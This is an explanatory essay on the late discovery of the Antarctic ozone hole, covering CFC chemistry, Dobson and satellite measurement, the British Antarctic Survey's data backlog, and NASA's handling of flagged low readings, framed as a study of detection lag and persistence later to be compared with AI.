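# The late discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and the long life of CFCs, with a comparison to AI

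## What is the ozone layer, and what did scientists expect CFCs to do to it?

The Antarctic ozone hole is an area over Antarctica where ozone drops well below its normal amount every spring. Chlorine and bromine from man-made gases cause the loss. Most of the chlorine comes from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used for decades in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey brought the hole to general notice with *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, which described a considerable fall in spring ozone there. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls these gases, in 1987, but the hole still opens every year.

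Two delays shaped the episode. The first was the detection lag, the time between the start of a harm and its recognition. Spring ozone over Antarctica had been falling since the late 1970s, so this lag was several years. The second was persistence, the time the cause of a harm stays active after people have recognised it. The CFCs already in the air by 1985 were going to destroy ozone well into the 21st century. Both measures also apply to harms from AI systems.

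### The ozone layer and how to measure it

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms, while an ordinary oxygen molecule has two. About 90 percent of the atmosphere's ozone is in the stratosphere, which begins 10 to 15 kilometres up and ends at about 50, according to *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023), a primer that accompanies the United Nations' scientific assessment of ozone. The ozone layer is the part of the stratosphere with the most ozone, between roughly 15 and 35 kilometres. Even there, only a few thousand of every billion molecules are ozone.

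This ozone forms when ultraviolet light from the sun splits an oxygen molecule into two atoms, and each atom joins another oxygen molecule. Other reactions, many of them natural, destroy ozone all the time. An extra way of destroying ozone therefore reduces the amount overhead, which depends on the balance between production and loss.

The ozone layer matters because it absorbs ultraviolet light from the Sun. *Why do we care about atmospheric ozone?*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), divides this light into three bands by wavelength. UV-C, from 100 to 280 nanometres (billionths of a metre), carries the most energy, and none of it reaches the ground. The layer absorbs most UV-B, from 280 to 315 nanometres. The UV-B that reaches the ground raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts, suppresses the immune system and damages crops. UV-A, from 315 to 400 nanometres,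 passes through almost freely. Thinning the ozone layer therefore mainly increases the UV-B that reaches the ground.

Total column ozone is all the ozone between the ground and space above one point. The standard way of measuring it from the ground goes back to Gordon Dobson, a British scientist who, according to NOAA's *The Dobson Spectrophotometer*, wanted to use ozone as a tracer of how the atmosphere circulates. The instrument that carries Dobson's name compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. The more ozone overhead, the dimmer the first becomes relative to the second. Leaving out the corrections for scattering by air and dust, the relation is

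ln(I₁/I₂) at the ground = ln(I₁/I₂) above the atmosphere − (α₁ − α₂) × m × X

Here I₁ and I₂ are the intensities at the two wavelengths, α₁ and α₂ are the strengths with which ozone absorbs them, m is the length of the light's slanting path compared with a vertical one, and X is the ozone column. The observer measures the left-hand side, gets the other terms except X from calibration, laboratory work and the height of the Sun, and solves for X. The method needs light, usually from the Sun and sometimes from the Moon, so polar records have long gaps in winter. NOAA's *How is ozone measured in the atmosphere?* dates the worldwide network of ozone-measuring stations to 1957, the start of the International Geophysical Year, a joint research campaign by many countries.

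The result is in Dobson units (DU). If brought down to the ground at standard temperature and pressure, 100 DU of ozone above a point would form a layer 1 millimetre thick. The global average is about 300 DU, or 3 millimetres, and NOAA's *How is total ozone distributed over the globe?* gives a typical range of 200 to 500 DU. The ozone hole is the area over Antarctica where the column falls below 220 DU in spring. At the South Pole on 17 October 2026, NOAA (2026) measured 105 DU, or about a millimetre.

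Much of the variation in the ozone column is natural. The tropics produce the most ozone, but slow high-altitude winds carry it towards the poles, so the column is usually thicker at high latitudes than at the equator. In the Northern Hemisphere it peaks in spring. Passing weather systems also change it from day to day. To detect a small man-made trend, scientists have to separate it from this natural variation.

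### CFCs and the argument of 1974

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. People used them to propel sprays, cool refrigerators, form the bubbles in plastic foam and clean industrial parts. They suited these jobs because they evaporate easily and react with almost nothing. By 1972 the world was making about 0.8 million tonnes a year of the two most common ones, CFC-11 and CFC-12. American production of such compounds had grown by almost 9 percent a year over the previous decade.

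In the early 1970s, scientists found both gases throughout the lower atmosphere, in amounts roughly equal to all that industry had ever produced, so apparently nothing was removing them. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases would eventually go.

Molina and Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs largely by elimination. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out and the sea does not take up much. They do not react with hydroxyl, the short-lived molecule that breaks down many other gases in the lower air. Sunlight near the ground does not break them down either, because they are transparent to every wavelength that gets that far. The only important way Molina and Rowland could find for CFCs to be destroyed was by rising to 20 to 40 kilometres, where ultraviolet light between about 175 and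 220 nanometres passes through a gap between the wavelengths that oxygen blocks and those that ozone blocks. That light has enough energy to break a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. The process is slow, and Molina and Rowland estimated that the gases last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere.

Because these gases are removed so slowly, they also have time to spread around the world. *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Solomon, 1999), a review of the science and its history, notes that CFC levels at the South Pole trail those of the Northern Hemisphere by only about a year. The total chlorine above Antarctica is nearly the same as above the industrial countries that released it.

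Once free, the chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a lone oxygen atom, and the two oxygen atoms form an ordinary oxygen molecule, releasing the chlorine. The net effect is O + O₃ → 2 O₂. This removes one ozone molecule and an oxygen atom that could have formed another. The chlorine is a catalyst because it comes out unchanged. Solomon credits the chlorine cycle to Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who published it the same year. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as the main source of the chlorine.

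The cycle pauses when a chlorine atom pulls a hydrogen atom off methane and becomes hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone. But hydroxyl can later free the chlorine, and the cycle starts again. It stops for good only when the air sinks back to the lower atmosphere and rain removes the chlorine. By then, a single chlorine atom can have destroyed many thousands of ozone molecules, according to NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*

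Molina and Rowland calculated that if production stayed at its 1972 rate, CFCs would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above every square centimetre of the Earth. That was comparable to the natural supply of nitric oxide, which helps to set the normal level of ozone through a similar cycle. Other researchers had estimated that aircraft adding nitric oxide to the stratosphere at that same rate would thin the ozone column by 6 percent. Chlorine monoxide also reacts with oxygen atoms about six times as fast as its nitrogen counterpart does. These comparisons made the danger plausible, though they did not amount to a forecast of ozone loss.

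CFCs take time to drift up to the height where they break apart, so the full effect of a release comes well after it. Molina and Rowland also warned that any observed effect on ozone would probably keep growing for a while, and that natural recovery could take about as long as the gases last, even if emissions fell. They acknowledged that their calculation covered only reactions between gases, and that hardly anyone knew what chlorine did on the surfaces of particles. Reactions on ice clouds turned out to be decisive in the ozone loss over Antarctica.

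### What the early 1980s expected

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), an account by two NASA scientists, describes the consensus by the early 1980s that ozone loss would appear first at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. The total ozone column, averaged over the globe, was expected to change by only about 1 percent per decade.

Scientists expected the loss high up because the second reaction needs loose oxygen atoms, which are plentiful only where strong ultraviolet light keeps splitting molecules. According to NOAA, the cycle matters most above about 30 kilometres. Ozone near 40 kilometres varies relatively little naturally, which should make a trend easier to see. But there is not much ozone at that height, so even a substantial loss there hardly alters the column. A loss of one percent of 300 DU over ten years is 3 DU, or three hundredths of a millimetre.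 Bhartia and McPeters write that nobody expected to see such a change in the data for a decade or longer, because ozone varies naturally and it is difficult to keep instruments calibrated that precisely.

These forecasts came mostly from one-dimensional models, which divide the atmosphere by altitude alone. They treat each level as uniform, so they cannot represent the South Pole separately. *Theoretical Predictions*, a chapter of the 1989 international ozone assessment, describes their treatment of air movement as a crude formula for vertical mixing, fitted to observations. Modellers used these models to calculate global averages. Two-dimensional models, which add latitude and can follow the seasons, existed by then but were less common in assessments. In 1985, Farman and colleagues objected that recent attempts to settle the forecast used one-dimensional models for 30° north, the latitude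 of Cairo, and that readers often took the results as estimates for the whole planet.

The forecast then guided the search. The US Congress had amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to require regular research on the ozone layer, and the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) was part of the result. For one of its appendices the council commissioned the Australian atmospheric scientist Barrie Pittock to review how soon anyone could detect a trend at a given altitude. Pittock, in *Detection of Trends in the Vertical Distribution of Ozone*, compared three methods. Balloons carried ozone sensors up to about 30 kilometres. Ground stations used the Umkehr method, which works out a rough vertical profile from Dobson readings taken while the Sun is low. The third method was a NASA satellite, Nimbus-7, in orbit since 1978. The smallest trends that each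 could establish with 95 percent confidence were:

| Method | Altitude | Region | Smallest detectable trend per decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Umkehr | middle stratosphere | northern temperate zone | about 10% |
| Balloons | 30 km | northern temperate zone | about 8% |
| Balloons | 30 km | whole globe | about 11% |
| Nimbus-7 | 40 km | whole globe | 1.4%, after ten years of data |

The satellite was the best hope for early detection, but ozone at these heights also rises and falls with the Sun's 11-year cycle of activity. Another scientist, Donald Heath, had already compared Nimbus-7 data with those of an earlier satellite and inferred an ozone loss of about 5 percent per decade at 38 to 40 kilometres. Pittock did not consider the loss well established, because the earlier instrument had drifted and Heath's correction for the solar cycle was open to dispute. Scientists might need measurements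 over a whole solar cycle to be confident that pollution was responsible.

Pittock advised concentrating on the altitudes where theory predicted the largest effect, 35 to 45 kilometres, and on the region with the most ground stations, the northern temperate zone. The council printed the appendix containing this advice without necessarily endorsing its views. The approach was sensible for detecting a change of 1 percent per decade, but it directed attention away from Antarctica. Only three of the 18 or so Umkehr stations then working were in the Southern Hemisphere, all in Australia, and only one southern station launched balloons regularly. Pittock did warn that results from the northern temperate zone could not be applied to other latitudes.

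Dobson instruments in Antarctica recorded the total ozone column there, but scientists had little reason to search the spring readings for damage from CFCs. The Sun is low in spring, so the ultraviolet that makes loose oxygen atoms is weak and the two-step cycle runs slowly. Researchers also thought that spring ozone over Antarctica varied widely with the weather, which would make a slow change hard to detect. Scientists at the British Antarctic Survey had earlier found that the values changed least from year to year around the end of January, so midsummer was the natural season to check.

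Solomon reports that by the late 1990s chlorine had removed about 10 percent of the ozone at 40 kilometres, as the gas-phase theory had predicted. Over Antarctica, however, about half of the entire ozone column was disappearing each September.

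## How was the ozone hole found at Halley, and why only in 1985?

Halley is a British research station on a floating ice shelf at 75.5° south, on the Atlantic side of Antarctica. Observers began measuring ozone there with a Dobson instrument in 1956, in preparation for the International Geophysical Year, and continued every year afterwards. They wanted to improve weather forecasts and check theories of how the atmosphere circulates, not to look for pollution.

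The readings went to the British Antarctic Survey in Cambridge, where three men eventually found the decline. Joe Farman had joined the Survey's predecessor in 1956 and spent two winters in Antarctica. According to the British Antarctic Survey's *Tributes to ozone hole expert* (2013), he became head of the physics section in 1976 and turned to Antarctic ozone because concern about damage to it was growing. This was almost a decade before the Survey reported any damage. Jonathan Shanklin, a physics graduate who could program, arrived in 1977. Brian Gardiner, also a physicist, did the essential quality control on the data.

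### The backlog

Observers wrote their readings on paper. Shanklin recalls in an essay for the National Library of Scotland that converting one reading into an ozone amount took about ten minutes with log tables and a slide rule. There could be a dozen readings a day, which would take two hours to convert. Farman and Hamilton (1975), in *Measurements of atmospheric ozone at the Argentine Islands and Halley Bay, 1957-72*, had converted the readings from the early years. The later ones piled up unconverted, and by chance they covered the years in which the ozone began to fall.

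Shanklin supervised two colleagues who typed the sheets into a computer. He wrote the programs that calculated the ozone, and worked backwards from the present. He describes the job in *Jon Shanklin* (1999), an oral history interview by the American Institute of Physics. Typists mixed up ones and sevens. Observers wrote down the station's clock time instead of universal time, entered the wrong code for the type of observation, or misread the dial so that 980 became 1020. Some of the resulting ozone values were close to zero and others around 600 DU. Shanklin corrected a reading if a single mistake would explain it, and sometimes if two would. If it took three, he deleted the reading.

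The Survey also had to calibrate its instruments. To turn a reading into an ozone amount, it needed to know C, the value the instrument would record above the atmosphere. On a clear day with steady ozone, readings taken at different heights of the Sun fall on a straight line when plotted against m, the length of the light's path through the atmosphere. Extending the line to m = 0 gives C. This method, called a Langley plot, let the Survey calibrate instruments in Antarctica without shipping them to a world standard and losing perhaps two years of observations. In *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977), Farman reported that he had found inconsistencies in the calibration constants and recalculated the whole series.

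### Why Farman distrusted October

The first hint came when the Survey was preparing for an open day. Newspapers at the time were reporting that spray cans and exhaust from the supersonic airliner Concorde could destroy the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely, and planned to reassure visitors by showing that the latest ozone values at Halley matched those of earlier decades. The values for the year as a whole roughly matched, but the October values were lower.

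Shanklin has dated the open day to 1983, but his accounts conflict. In the AIP interview he places the first signs in the late 1970s, but adds that later events have probably influenced his memory. In the essay he puts the open day before a voyage to Antarctica that he began in December 1981. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, mentions an October 1983 letter from the Survey to NASA. That fits the 1983 date, since Shanklin remembers writing to an American satellite group after the open day. He quite possibly noticed one low October earlier and has merged the two occasions. If so, the Survey had a hint of the problem several years before it published.

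When Shanklin took the low values to Farman, Farman replied that October did not really count. He had a good reason, because an October average depends heavily on the weather. In winter the polar vortex, a ring of strong winds, isolates the cold air over Antarctica. When the vortex breaks down in spring, total column ozone rises sharply, and Farman's 1977 paper notes that large fluctuations often come before the rise. The date of the breakdown varies from year to year.

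Measurements from Syowa, a Japanese station on the Antarctic coast, show how large the swings can be. *Preliminary result of ozone observations at Syowa Station* (Chubachi, 1984) reported that on 28 October 1982 the ozone column there rose from 240 to 380 DU within 34 hours. This 140 DU rise was larger than the entire fall in October ozone that the British team later announced.

When the Survey checked its data after the 1974 warning about CFCs, it therefore used the steadier months of February and March and found nothing. Shanklin remembers that he and his colleagues thought any significant change was 50 or 100 years away.

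Ozone was low again the following October, but Farman was still not persuaded. Observers in Antarctica occasionally remarked that the spring values looked low. Shanklin now concentrated on the Halley sheets, and he thinks that in 1982 or 1983 he was able to show a systematic fall.

The graph that convinced the team plotted the lowest 11-day mean of each spring and showed a steady decline. This measure avoids most of Farman's objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the column stands at 200 DU until the vortex breaks down and at 340 DU afterwards. If the breakdown comes at the end of October, the October average is 200 DU. If it comes at the end of 10 October, the average is about 295 DU, even though the air inside the vortex held just as little ozone. The lowest 11-day mean is 200 DU in both cases, as long as the readings begin in September. Averaging over 11 days also smooths out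 single bad readings and passing weather.

Shanklin wrote a draft paper, dated 2 November 1984, and gave it to Farman, Gardiner and the head of their division. The draft included straight-line fits for January, where a fall in ozone was doubtful, and for October, where it was clear.

### Ruling out a fault in the instrument

A large, unexpected change in one instrument's readings usually means the instrument is faulty. The team had an unusually good check on this. On the voyage that began in December 1981, Shanklin took a new Dobson instrument, number 123, to Halley and ran it for a fortnight beside number 31, which was already there. The hut had room for only one, so the new instrument stood outside on cardboard on the snow.

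The two instruments disagreed at first. The air was at about −12 °C, while the new instrument had been calibrated in Britain at roughly 15 to 25 °C. Its prisms were made of fused quartz, which responds to cold differently from the natural quartz in older instruments, and the manufacturer's temperature correction was wrong for one pair of wavelengths. Shanklin worked out a better correction by scanning across a known wavelength at which ozone absorbs strongly, and the two instruments then agreed. Number 31 went back to Britain and number 123 stayed, so the low ozone readings in later springs did not depend on the old instrument. The Survey had planned the purchase anyway, to rotate instruments between its stations, but by then the low values had also made it keen to check the readings.

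The best argument against a fault was the season. Ozone was falling in October but not in March, and it is hard to think of a fault that would come and go each year. The team worked through the candidates:

- **Temperature.** The hut had a thermostat, and the monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal change.
- **Dirt on the optics.** This would have caused a jump in the lamp readings. The method also subtracts one pair of wavelengths from another, so changes that affect all of them equally cancel out.
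- **The observers.** They changed every two years, and the fall continued regardless.
- **Pointing the instrument badly.** Tests in Antarctica showed that this altered the result by only a few DU.

A wrong calibration constant would not explain the spring fall either. An error in the constant, C, causes an ozone error inversely proportional to the path m. This path is longest when the Sun is low, so a bad constant would distort midsummer values more than spring ones, the reverse of what the team saw. Low-Sun readings do have other problems, so *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985* (Shanklin, 2017) treats 6 September to 6 April as the main observing season, but October falls well inside it. Shanklin believed the calibration was good to about 10 percent, and the fall was around 30 percent.

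### The paper of May 1985

Shanklin remembers that his draft met with near silence. Farman and Gardiner checked everything, including some of the calculations by hand, and asked him to go through the data once more. Farman also felt that a paper for *Nature* needed an explanation as well as observations, and began looking for one. According to Shanklin, Farman would have gone on checking indefinitely, but Gardiner kept pressing him to publish. The paper was ready to send around Christmas 1984, and *Nature* published it on 16 May 1985.

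*Joseph Farman 1930-2013* (Grundmann, 2013) recounts an interview in which Farman said that ICI, a chemical company that made CFCs, had obtained a copy of the ozone paper before publication and telephoned to say that it was not science and must not appear. Farman agreed that it proved nothing about CFCs, but said he would publish it anyway. He later learned that the head of his division had written to the Met Office, the British weather service, opposing publication because it would be embarrassing if Farman's inferences were wrong. Shanklin has a milder memory of the head of division, who he recalls returned the draft with many suggested improvements. There is no sign that either intervention delayed the paper.

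The central result was the October record at Halley. *Antarctic springtime decrease of ozone*, a Japanese review (Ogawa and Shibasaki, 1987), describes a series running from 1957 to 1984. October averages varied little from about 300 DU until the late 1970s, then fell quickly to below 200 DU in 1984. Schmidt puts the first October value under 200 DU a year earlier. Shanklin's later edition of the Halley data uses newer figures for how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength, which shifts all the values somewhat, so differences of a few DU mean little. In either version, October ozone over Halley had fallen by about a third.

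The team plotted the amounts of two CFCs in the air alongside the ozone values, with the CFC axis upside down so that the rising CFCs followed the falling ozone. The graph was striking but weak evidence, and Shanklin later said he was a little surprised that they got away with it. Anyone drawing such a graph can make almost any steady rise match a steady fall by choosing the zero and scale of the second axis. The match also could not show whether CFCs or something else that had increased over the same years caused the ozone loss.

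Farman and colleagues' better argument was that the circulation in the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, which made it harder to blame the ozone loss on winds bringing in different air. In a British Library interview, which a reader quotes below Schmidt's article, Farman said that measurements of the upper air showed no shift in wind or temperature over the five years in which ozone had fallen sharply. People still told the team that winds explained all of the loss.

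For the chemistry, Farman and colleagues started from the extreme cold that lasts from midwinter until several weeks after the spring equinox. They suggested that it made the Antarctic stratosphere uniquely sensitive to chlorine released from CFCs. Chlorine monoxide reacts with nitric oxide:

ClO + NO → Cl + NO₂

More chlorine therefore changes the ratio of nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) to nitric oxide (NO). The authors thought that this change, together with how ultraviolet light varies with height near the pole, could explain the ozone loss.

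Farman and colleagues' explanation was about half right. Chlorine from CFCs was the cause, and both the cold and the returning sunlight were essential, but the shift in the nitrogen ratio was not the main mechanism. In the cold, below about −78 °C, clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on their surfaces turn the chlorine into a form that attacks ozone. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues proposed such reactions in 1986 in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, and aircraft measurements the next year gave strong evidence that chlorine was responsible. The mistake about the chemistry did not affect Farman and colleagues' ozone observations.

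### Why Halley, and what Chubachi saw at Syowa

Halley was a lucky place to have a long ozone record. At the South Pole the Sun rises only around the September equinox, and Shanklin says that by the time it is high enough for measurements, most of the ozone hole has gone. Halley is far enough north for observations to begin at the end of August. It also benefits because the hole's centre is often displaced from the pole towards the Atlantic. The Survey's other long record came from Faraday, on the Antarctic Peninsula. The edge of the hole moves back and forth over Faraday, so the ozone column there can change by half from one day to the next. Faraday's record also showed the decline, but less clearly.

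The record was also unbroken, and observers had used the same technique throughout. Its 28 Octobers covered more than two of the Sun's 11-year cycles, enough to make a solar explanation look unlikely. In the early 1980s the Survey was looking for savings, and the ozone programme at Halley was a candidate for cuts because nothing seemed to be changing. In his short retirement speech in 1990, transcribed in British Antarctic Survey's *A recording of the Retirement Presentation to J.C Farman* (2023), Farman asked colleagues to keep going to Antarctica and collecting data.

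Shigeru Chubachi, of Japan's Meteorological Research Institute, had recorded the same loss from Syowa, at 69° south. From February 1982 to January 1983, he and his colleagues measured total ozone, using moonlight in winter, and launched 49 balloons with ozone sensors. Ogawa and Shibasaki credit Chubachi with being the first to show clearly that Antarctic ozone reaches its yearly minimum in spring. The lowest value in October 1982 was the lowest Syowa had recorded until then. The American station at the South Pole also recorded unusually low values that spring.

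Chubachi presented a poster at an ozone conference in Greece in 1984 and published a paper that December, ahead of the British team. Neither attracted much attention, partly because the paper's summary describes the two yearly maxima and the sudden jump of 28 October but not the low values before the jump. Chubachi had set out to study how the atmosphere moves ozone around. He also appears not to have known about Halley, since he wrote that only Syowa and the South Pole were measuring ozone in Antarctica. In a second-hand account, given in a comment under Schmidt's article, Martin Heimann says that people at the conference told Chubachi to check his calibration.

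Syowa's measurements went back to the 1960s, with gaps, although it is sometimes said that the Japanese had only one year of data. Chubachi's paper covered one year. Tsukamura, Yano and colleagues, the weather team who wintered at Syowa in 1983, listed reduced October ozone among the year's remarkable features. While preparing the British paper, Shanklin had looked up the published figures for Syowa and other stations. Most were consistent with a fall, but the records were patchy or the stations badly placed. He did not come across Chubachi's paper until long afterwards. Chubachi lacked a long series to compare the low spring with, and he did not present it as part of a trend.

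### How long was the delay?

The start of the decline is a little uncertain. Solomon, Garcia and colleagues date it to about 1975. The University at Albany's *Measured Ozone Depletion* puts the first signs, with hindsight, around 1976, and Ogawa and Shibasaki place the start of the rapid fall in the late 1970s. Detection therefore lagged the start of the decline by roughly six to ten years.

Nobody could have recognised the decline in its first year, but a rough calculation suggests when it became larger than the noise. If October ozone fell evenly from 300 DU in 1975 to 200 DU in 1984, it fell by about 11 DU a year. Calibration was good to about 10 percent, or 30 DU. With another 30 DU allowed for weather, the decline would have stood out once it passed 60 DU, in about 1980. The real decline was slower at first, so somewhere between 1980 and 1982 seems a fair estimate. The allowance for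 weather is a guess, and a larger one would push the date later.

| Stage | Date | Time until publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October ozone begins to fall | 1975 to 1979 | about 6 to 10 years |
| The fall exceeds ordinary variation and calibration error | about 1980 to 1982 | about 3 to 5 years |
| Shanklin finishes his draft | November 1984 | 6½ months |
| The paper is ready for *Nature* | around Christmas 1984 | 5 months |

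The final checks and the search for an explanation took half a year, only a small part of the delay. That was not long for a result that contradicted every forecast, and the checks made the paper difficult to dismiss. Farman had delayed the work longer by waiting for more than one or two Octobers with low ozone, but a single low October was poor evidence because spring ozone varies so much with the weather.

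The remaining explanations are the backlog and the expectation that any loss would be small, and they are hard to separate. Because the Survey expected a small loss, it looked at the wrong months in the 1970s, and nobody saw much urgency in working through the sheets. The backlog in turn kept that expectation from being tested. Farman's objection to October was sound as long as he had only a few years to compare. Answering it meant calculating something like the lowest 11-day mean for every spring since the 1950s, which required the daily values to be in a computer. The expectation was probably more important than the backlog, because an organisation that believed it might find a 30 percent loss would have found someone to do two tedious hours of arithmetic a day.

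In the British Library interview, Farman attributed the delay more broadly to a gulf between the people who wrote papers and those who made observations. He said the theoretical chemists had no idea what the real Antarctic atmosphere was like. In hindsight, it seemed obvious to him that Antarctica was the place to look, and he included himself among those who had missed it.

Shanklin says the backlog helped in one way, because someone who processes readings as they arrive tends to look only at the latest ones and can easily miss a gradual fall. He came to the data after a gap of several years, with no training in meteorology and no idea which months were supposed to matter, and compared recent Octobers directly with those of the 1960s.

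## Did NASA throw away the satellite readings?

Three men from the British Antarctic Survey, using a hand-operated instrument at one station, published the ozone decline before NASA did. While the Survey worked through its backlog of paper, NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite was measuring ozone over the whole continent. The satellite went into orbit on 24 October 1978. NASA's *Nimbus-7 TOMS Instrument and Satellite Information* lists its ozone mapper as working from November 1978 to May 1993, a period that covers nearly all of the steep decline.

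Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the satellite data, say that NASA kept the very low readings and noticed them almost a year before the British paper of May 1985 appeared. They complain that many scientific textbooks repeat the popular story, in which NASA had programmed its computers to throw away such readings because nobody believed ozone could fall so far. In that story, NASA learned of its mistake from the British paper, then went back to its data and found the hole. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, so documents from the time should count for more than their recollections.

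### How Nimbus-7 measured ozone

Nimbus-7 carried two ultraviolet ozone instruments. The Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) mapped total column ozone over the globe. The Solar Backscatter Ultraviolet instrument (SBUV) also measured how ozone varied with height. A Dobson instrument measures sunlight from the ground, while these two measured the sunlight that air, cloud and ground sent back to space. Ozone absorbs some of this light on the way down and again on the way up, so more ultraviolet comes back where the ozone is thin. CEDA's *The TOMS instrument and data products*, a guide from a British data centre, lists six wavelengths for a later TOMS launched in 1996, from 308.6 to 360 nanometres. Ozone absorbs most strongly at the short end of that range, so TOMS could measure ozone by comparing wavelengths, as a Dobson instrument does.

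The returning light also depends on the height of the ozone. Different distributions of ozone by height, called profiles, can return nearly the same light, so a small error in measuring the light can become a large error in the ozone estimate. Bhartia and McPeters trace the remedy to a 1967 paper by J. V. Dave and Carleton Mateer. The method starts with a standard set of typical profiles, based on measurements from balloons and ground stations. The computer calculates how much light each profile would return and finds the ones closest to the satellite's measurement.

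Suppose, with invented numbers, that the brightness ratio between two wavelengths should be 0.40 for the standard profile with 250 DU and 0.35 for the one with 300 DU. If the satellite measures 0.37, that is three-fifths of the way from 0.40 to 0.35, so the column is about 280 DU.

In 1984 NASA's software used 21 standard profiles, ranging from 200 to 650 DU. It had no profile below 200 DU, so it could not reliably calculate the amount in a column well below that level. It flagged such readings as doubtful but did not delete them. McPeters gave the threshold for flagging as 180 DU in a letter in the IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

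McPeters's letter also explains why NASA wanted a threshold. TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and some were bound to be bad because of faults in encoding or transmission. Random noise mattered more when the Sun was low, as it is over Antarctica in early spring, so a very low reading from there was easy to doubt. Before 1983, nobody had reported a reliable measurement under 180 DU anywhere.

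The software kept the flagged readings, but people using the data did not necessarily see them. If, for example, ten readings inside the hole included seven flagged ones at 160 DU and three unflagged ones at 210 DU, their average would be 175 DU. Leaving out the flagged readings would raise the average to 210 DU, because only the highest readings would remain. Bhartia and McPeters themselves write of a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica when NASA first processed the readings from September and October 1983.

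### What NASA saw in 1984

In mid-1984, NASA was still almost nine months behind in processing the satellite's measurements. Contamination on the optics had degraded both instruments within a year of launch, and an international panel had judged them unsuitable for detecting the small ozone changes that models predicted. In about 1983, the Ozone Processing Team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, which turned the measurements into ozone values, found a way to improve the column record. But slow computers and the lack of digital links for sending the data still delayed its work.

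It therefore reached the data for October 1983 only in the middle of 1984. Bhartia and McPeters date this to June, McPeters, in an earlier letter, to July, and Schmidt to August. In that data, the number of readings flagged as too low jumped. According to McPeters, 1983 was the first year the hole was deep enough for readings to fall below the 180 DU threshold.

The team first suspected the satellite, which had a design life of one year and had been in orbit for more than five. But Schmidt notes that the values outside the polar vortex were normal, and a failing instrument would probably have gone wrong elsewhere too. The team then looked for a measurement from the ground. An archive in Canada collected ozone data from stations around the world and published them in volumes called the Red Books. One of these stations was the American station at the South Pole, which NASA trusted and had often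 used to check satellites. Its figures were about 300 DU, while the satellite showed less than 180.

The satellite's readings were correct. From October to December 1983, observers at the South Pole had taken their readings on the wrong wavelengths, and in 1986 the scientists responsible for the record declared those values wrong and impossible to correct. In mid-1984, however, it was reasonable for NASA to doubt the satellite, because it was ageing and its strange result conflicted with an ordinary one from a trusted station.

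The British Antarctic Survey had better data from Halley but did not send them to the Canadian archive. McPeters wrote that the South Pole was the only ground station with data available at the time. That may be true of October 1983, but the Red Books also held the earlier Antarctic records in which Shanklin had found signs of a fall. NASA was trying to find out whether one month's odd readings were real, so it had less reason to go through the older volumes.

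In October 1984, the South Pole station sent new readings directly to NASA, and they agreed with the satellite. In December, Bhartia, Donald Heath and Albert Fleig submitted an abstract for a conference to be held in Prague the following August. Heath led the science team for both instruments, and Pittock had questioned his estimate of ozone loss near 40 kilometres. The abstract's title mentions unusually small amounts of ozone in October 1983 and October 1984. The British paper reported a decline over many years, which was a more important finding than two unusual Octobers. Bhartia and McPeters concede that the decline was the real surprise.

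*Nature* published the British paper after the NASA abstract had been submitted but before the conference in Prague. At the conference, Bhartia showed a map for 1 October 1983 with low ozone across the continent. Another slide compared 3 October 1983 with 3 October 1979 and showed that ozone had fallen steeply over Antarctica but not at lower latitudes. Halley's instrument could measure only the air above one station, so these maps were the first evidence of how large the affected area was.

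To draw the maps, the team had needed profiles for very low ozone, and nobody had yet measured any. It made them by extending the two lowest standard profiles in a straight line. If P₂₀₀ and P₂₅₀ are the amounts of ozone at a given height in the 200 and 250 DU profiles, the amount for a column of X is

P(X) = P₂₀₀ + (X − 200)/50 × (P₂₅₀ − P₂₀₀)

For 150 DU this gives P₂₀₀ − (P₂₅₀ − P₂₀₀), so the new profile lies as far below the 200 DU profile as the 250 DU profile lies above it. Balloon measurements later showed that the extrapolated profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere. This did not cause a large error in the total column, and a corrected map for 1 October 1983 shows much the same pattern as the original.

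Later in August, scientists discussed the results at a meeting in Salzburg that Heath had organised. Sherwood Rowland, who was there, borrowed the first map and gave it to the *New York Times*, which printed it with an article on 7 November 1985. Schmidt credits that article with the first public use of the word "hole". In August 1986, Stolarski, Krueger, Schoeberl and colleagues published NASA's first full journal paper, *Nimbus 7 satellite measurements of the springtime Antarctic ozone decrease*, in *Nature*. They had reprocessed the data with additional low profiles and found a decline across the whole polar vortex that agreed with the low values at Halley. A short NASA summary, Stolarski's *Nimbus 7 SBUV/TOMS Measurements of the Springtime Antarctic Ozone Hole*, adds that the region of greatest loss had clear edges and a structure much like that of the vortex.

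| Stage | Date | Time since the previous stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nimbus-7 takes the readings | October 1983 | |
| NASA processes them | June to August 1984 | 8 to 10 months |
| New South Pole readings agree | October 1984 | 2 to 4 months |
| NASA submits the abstract | December 1984 | 2 months |
| Bhartia shows the map in Prague | August 1985 | 8 months |
| The *New York Times* prints a map | November 1985 | 3 months |
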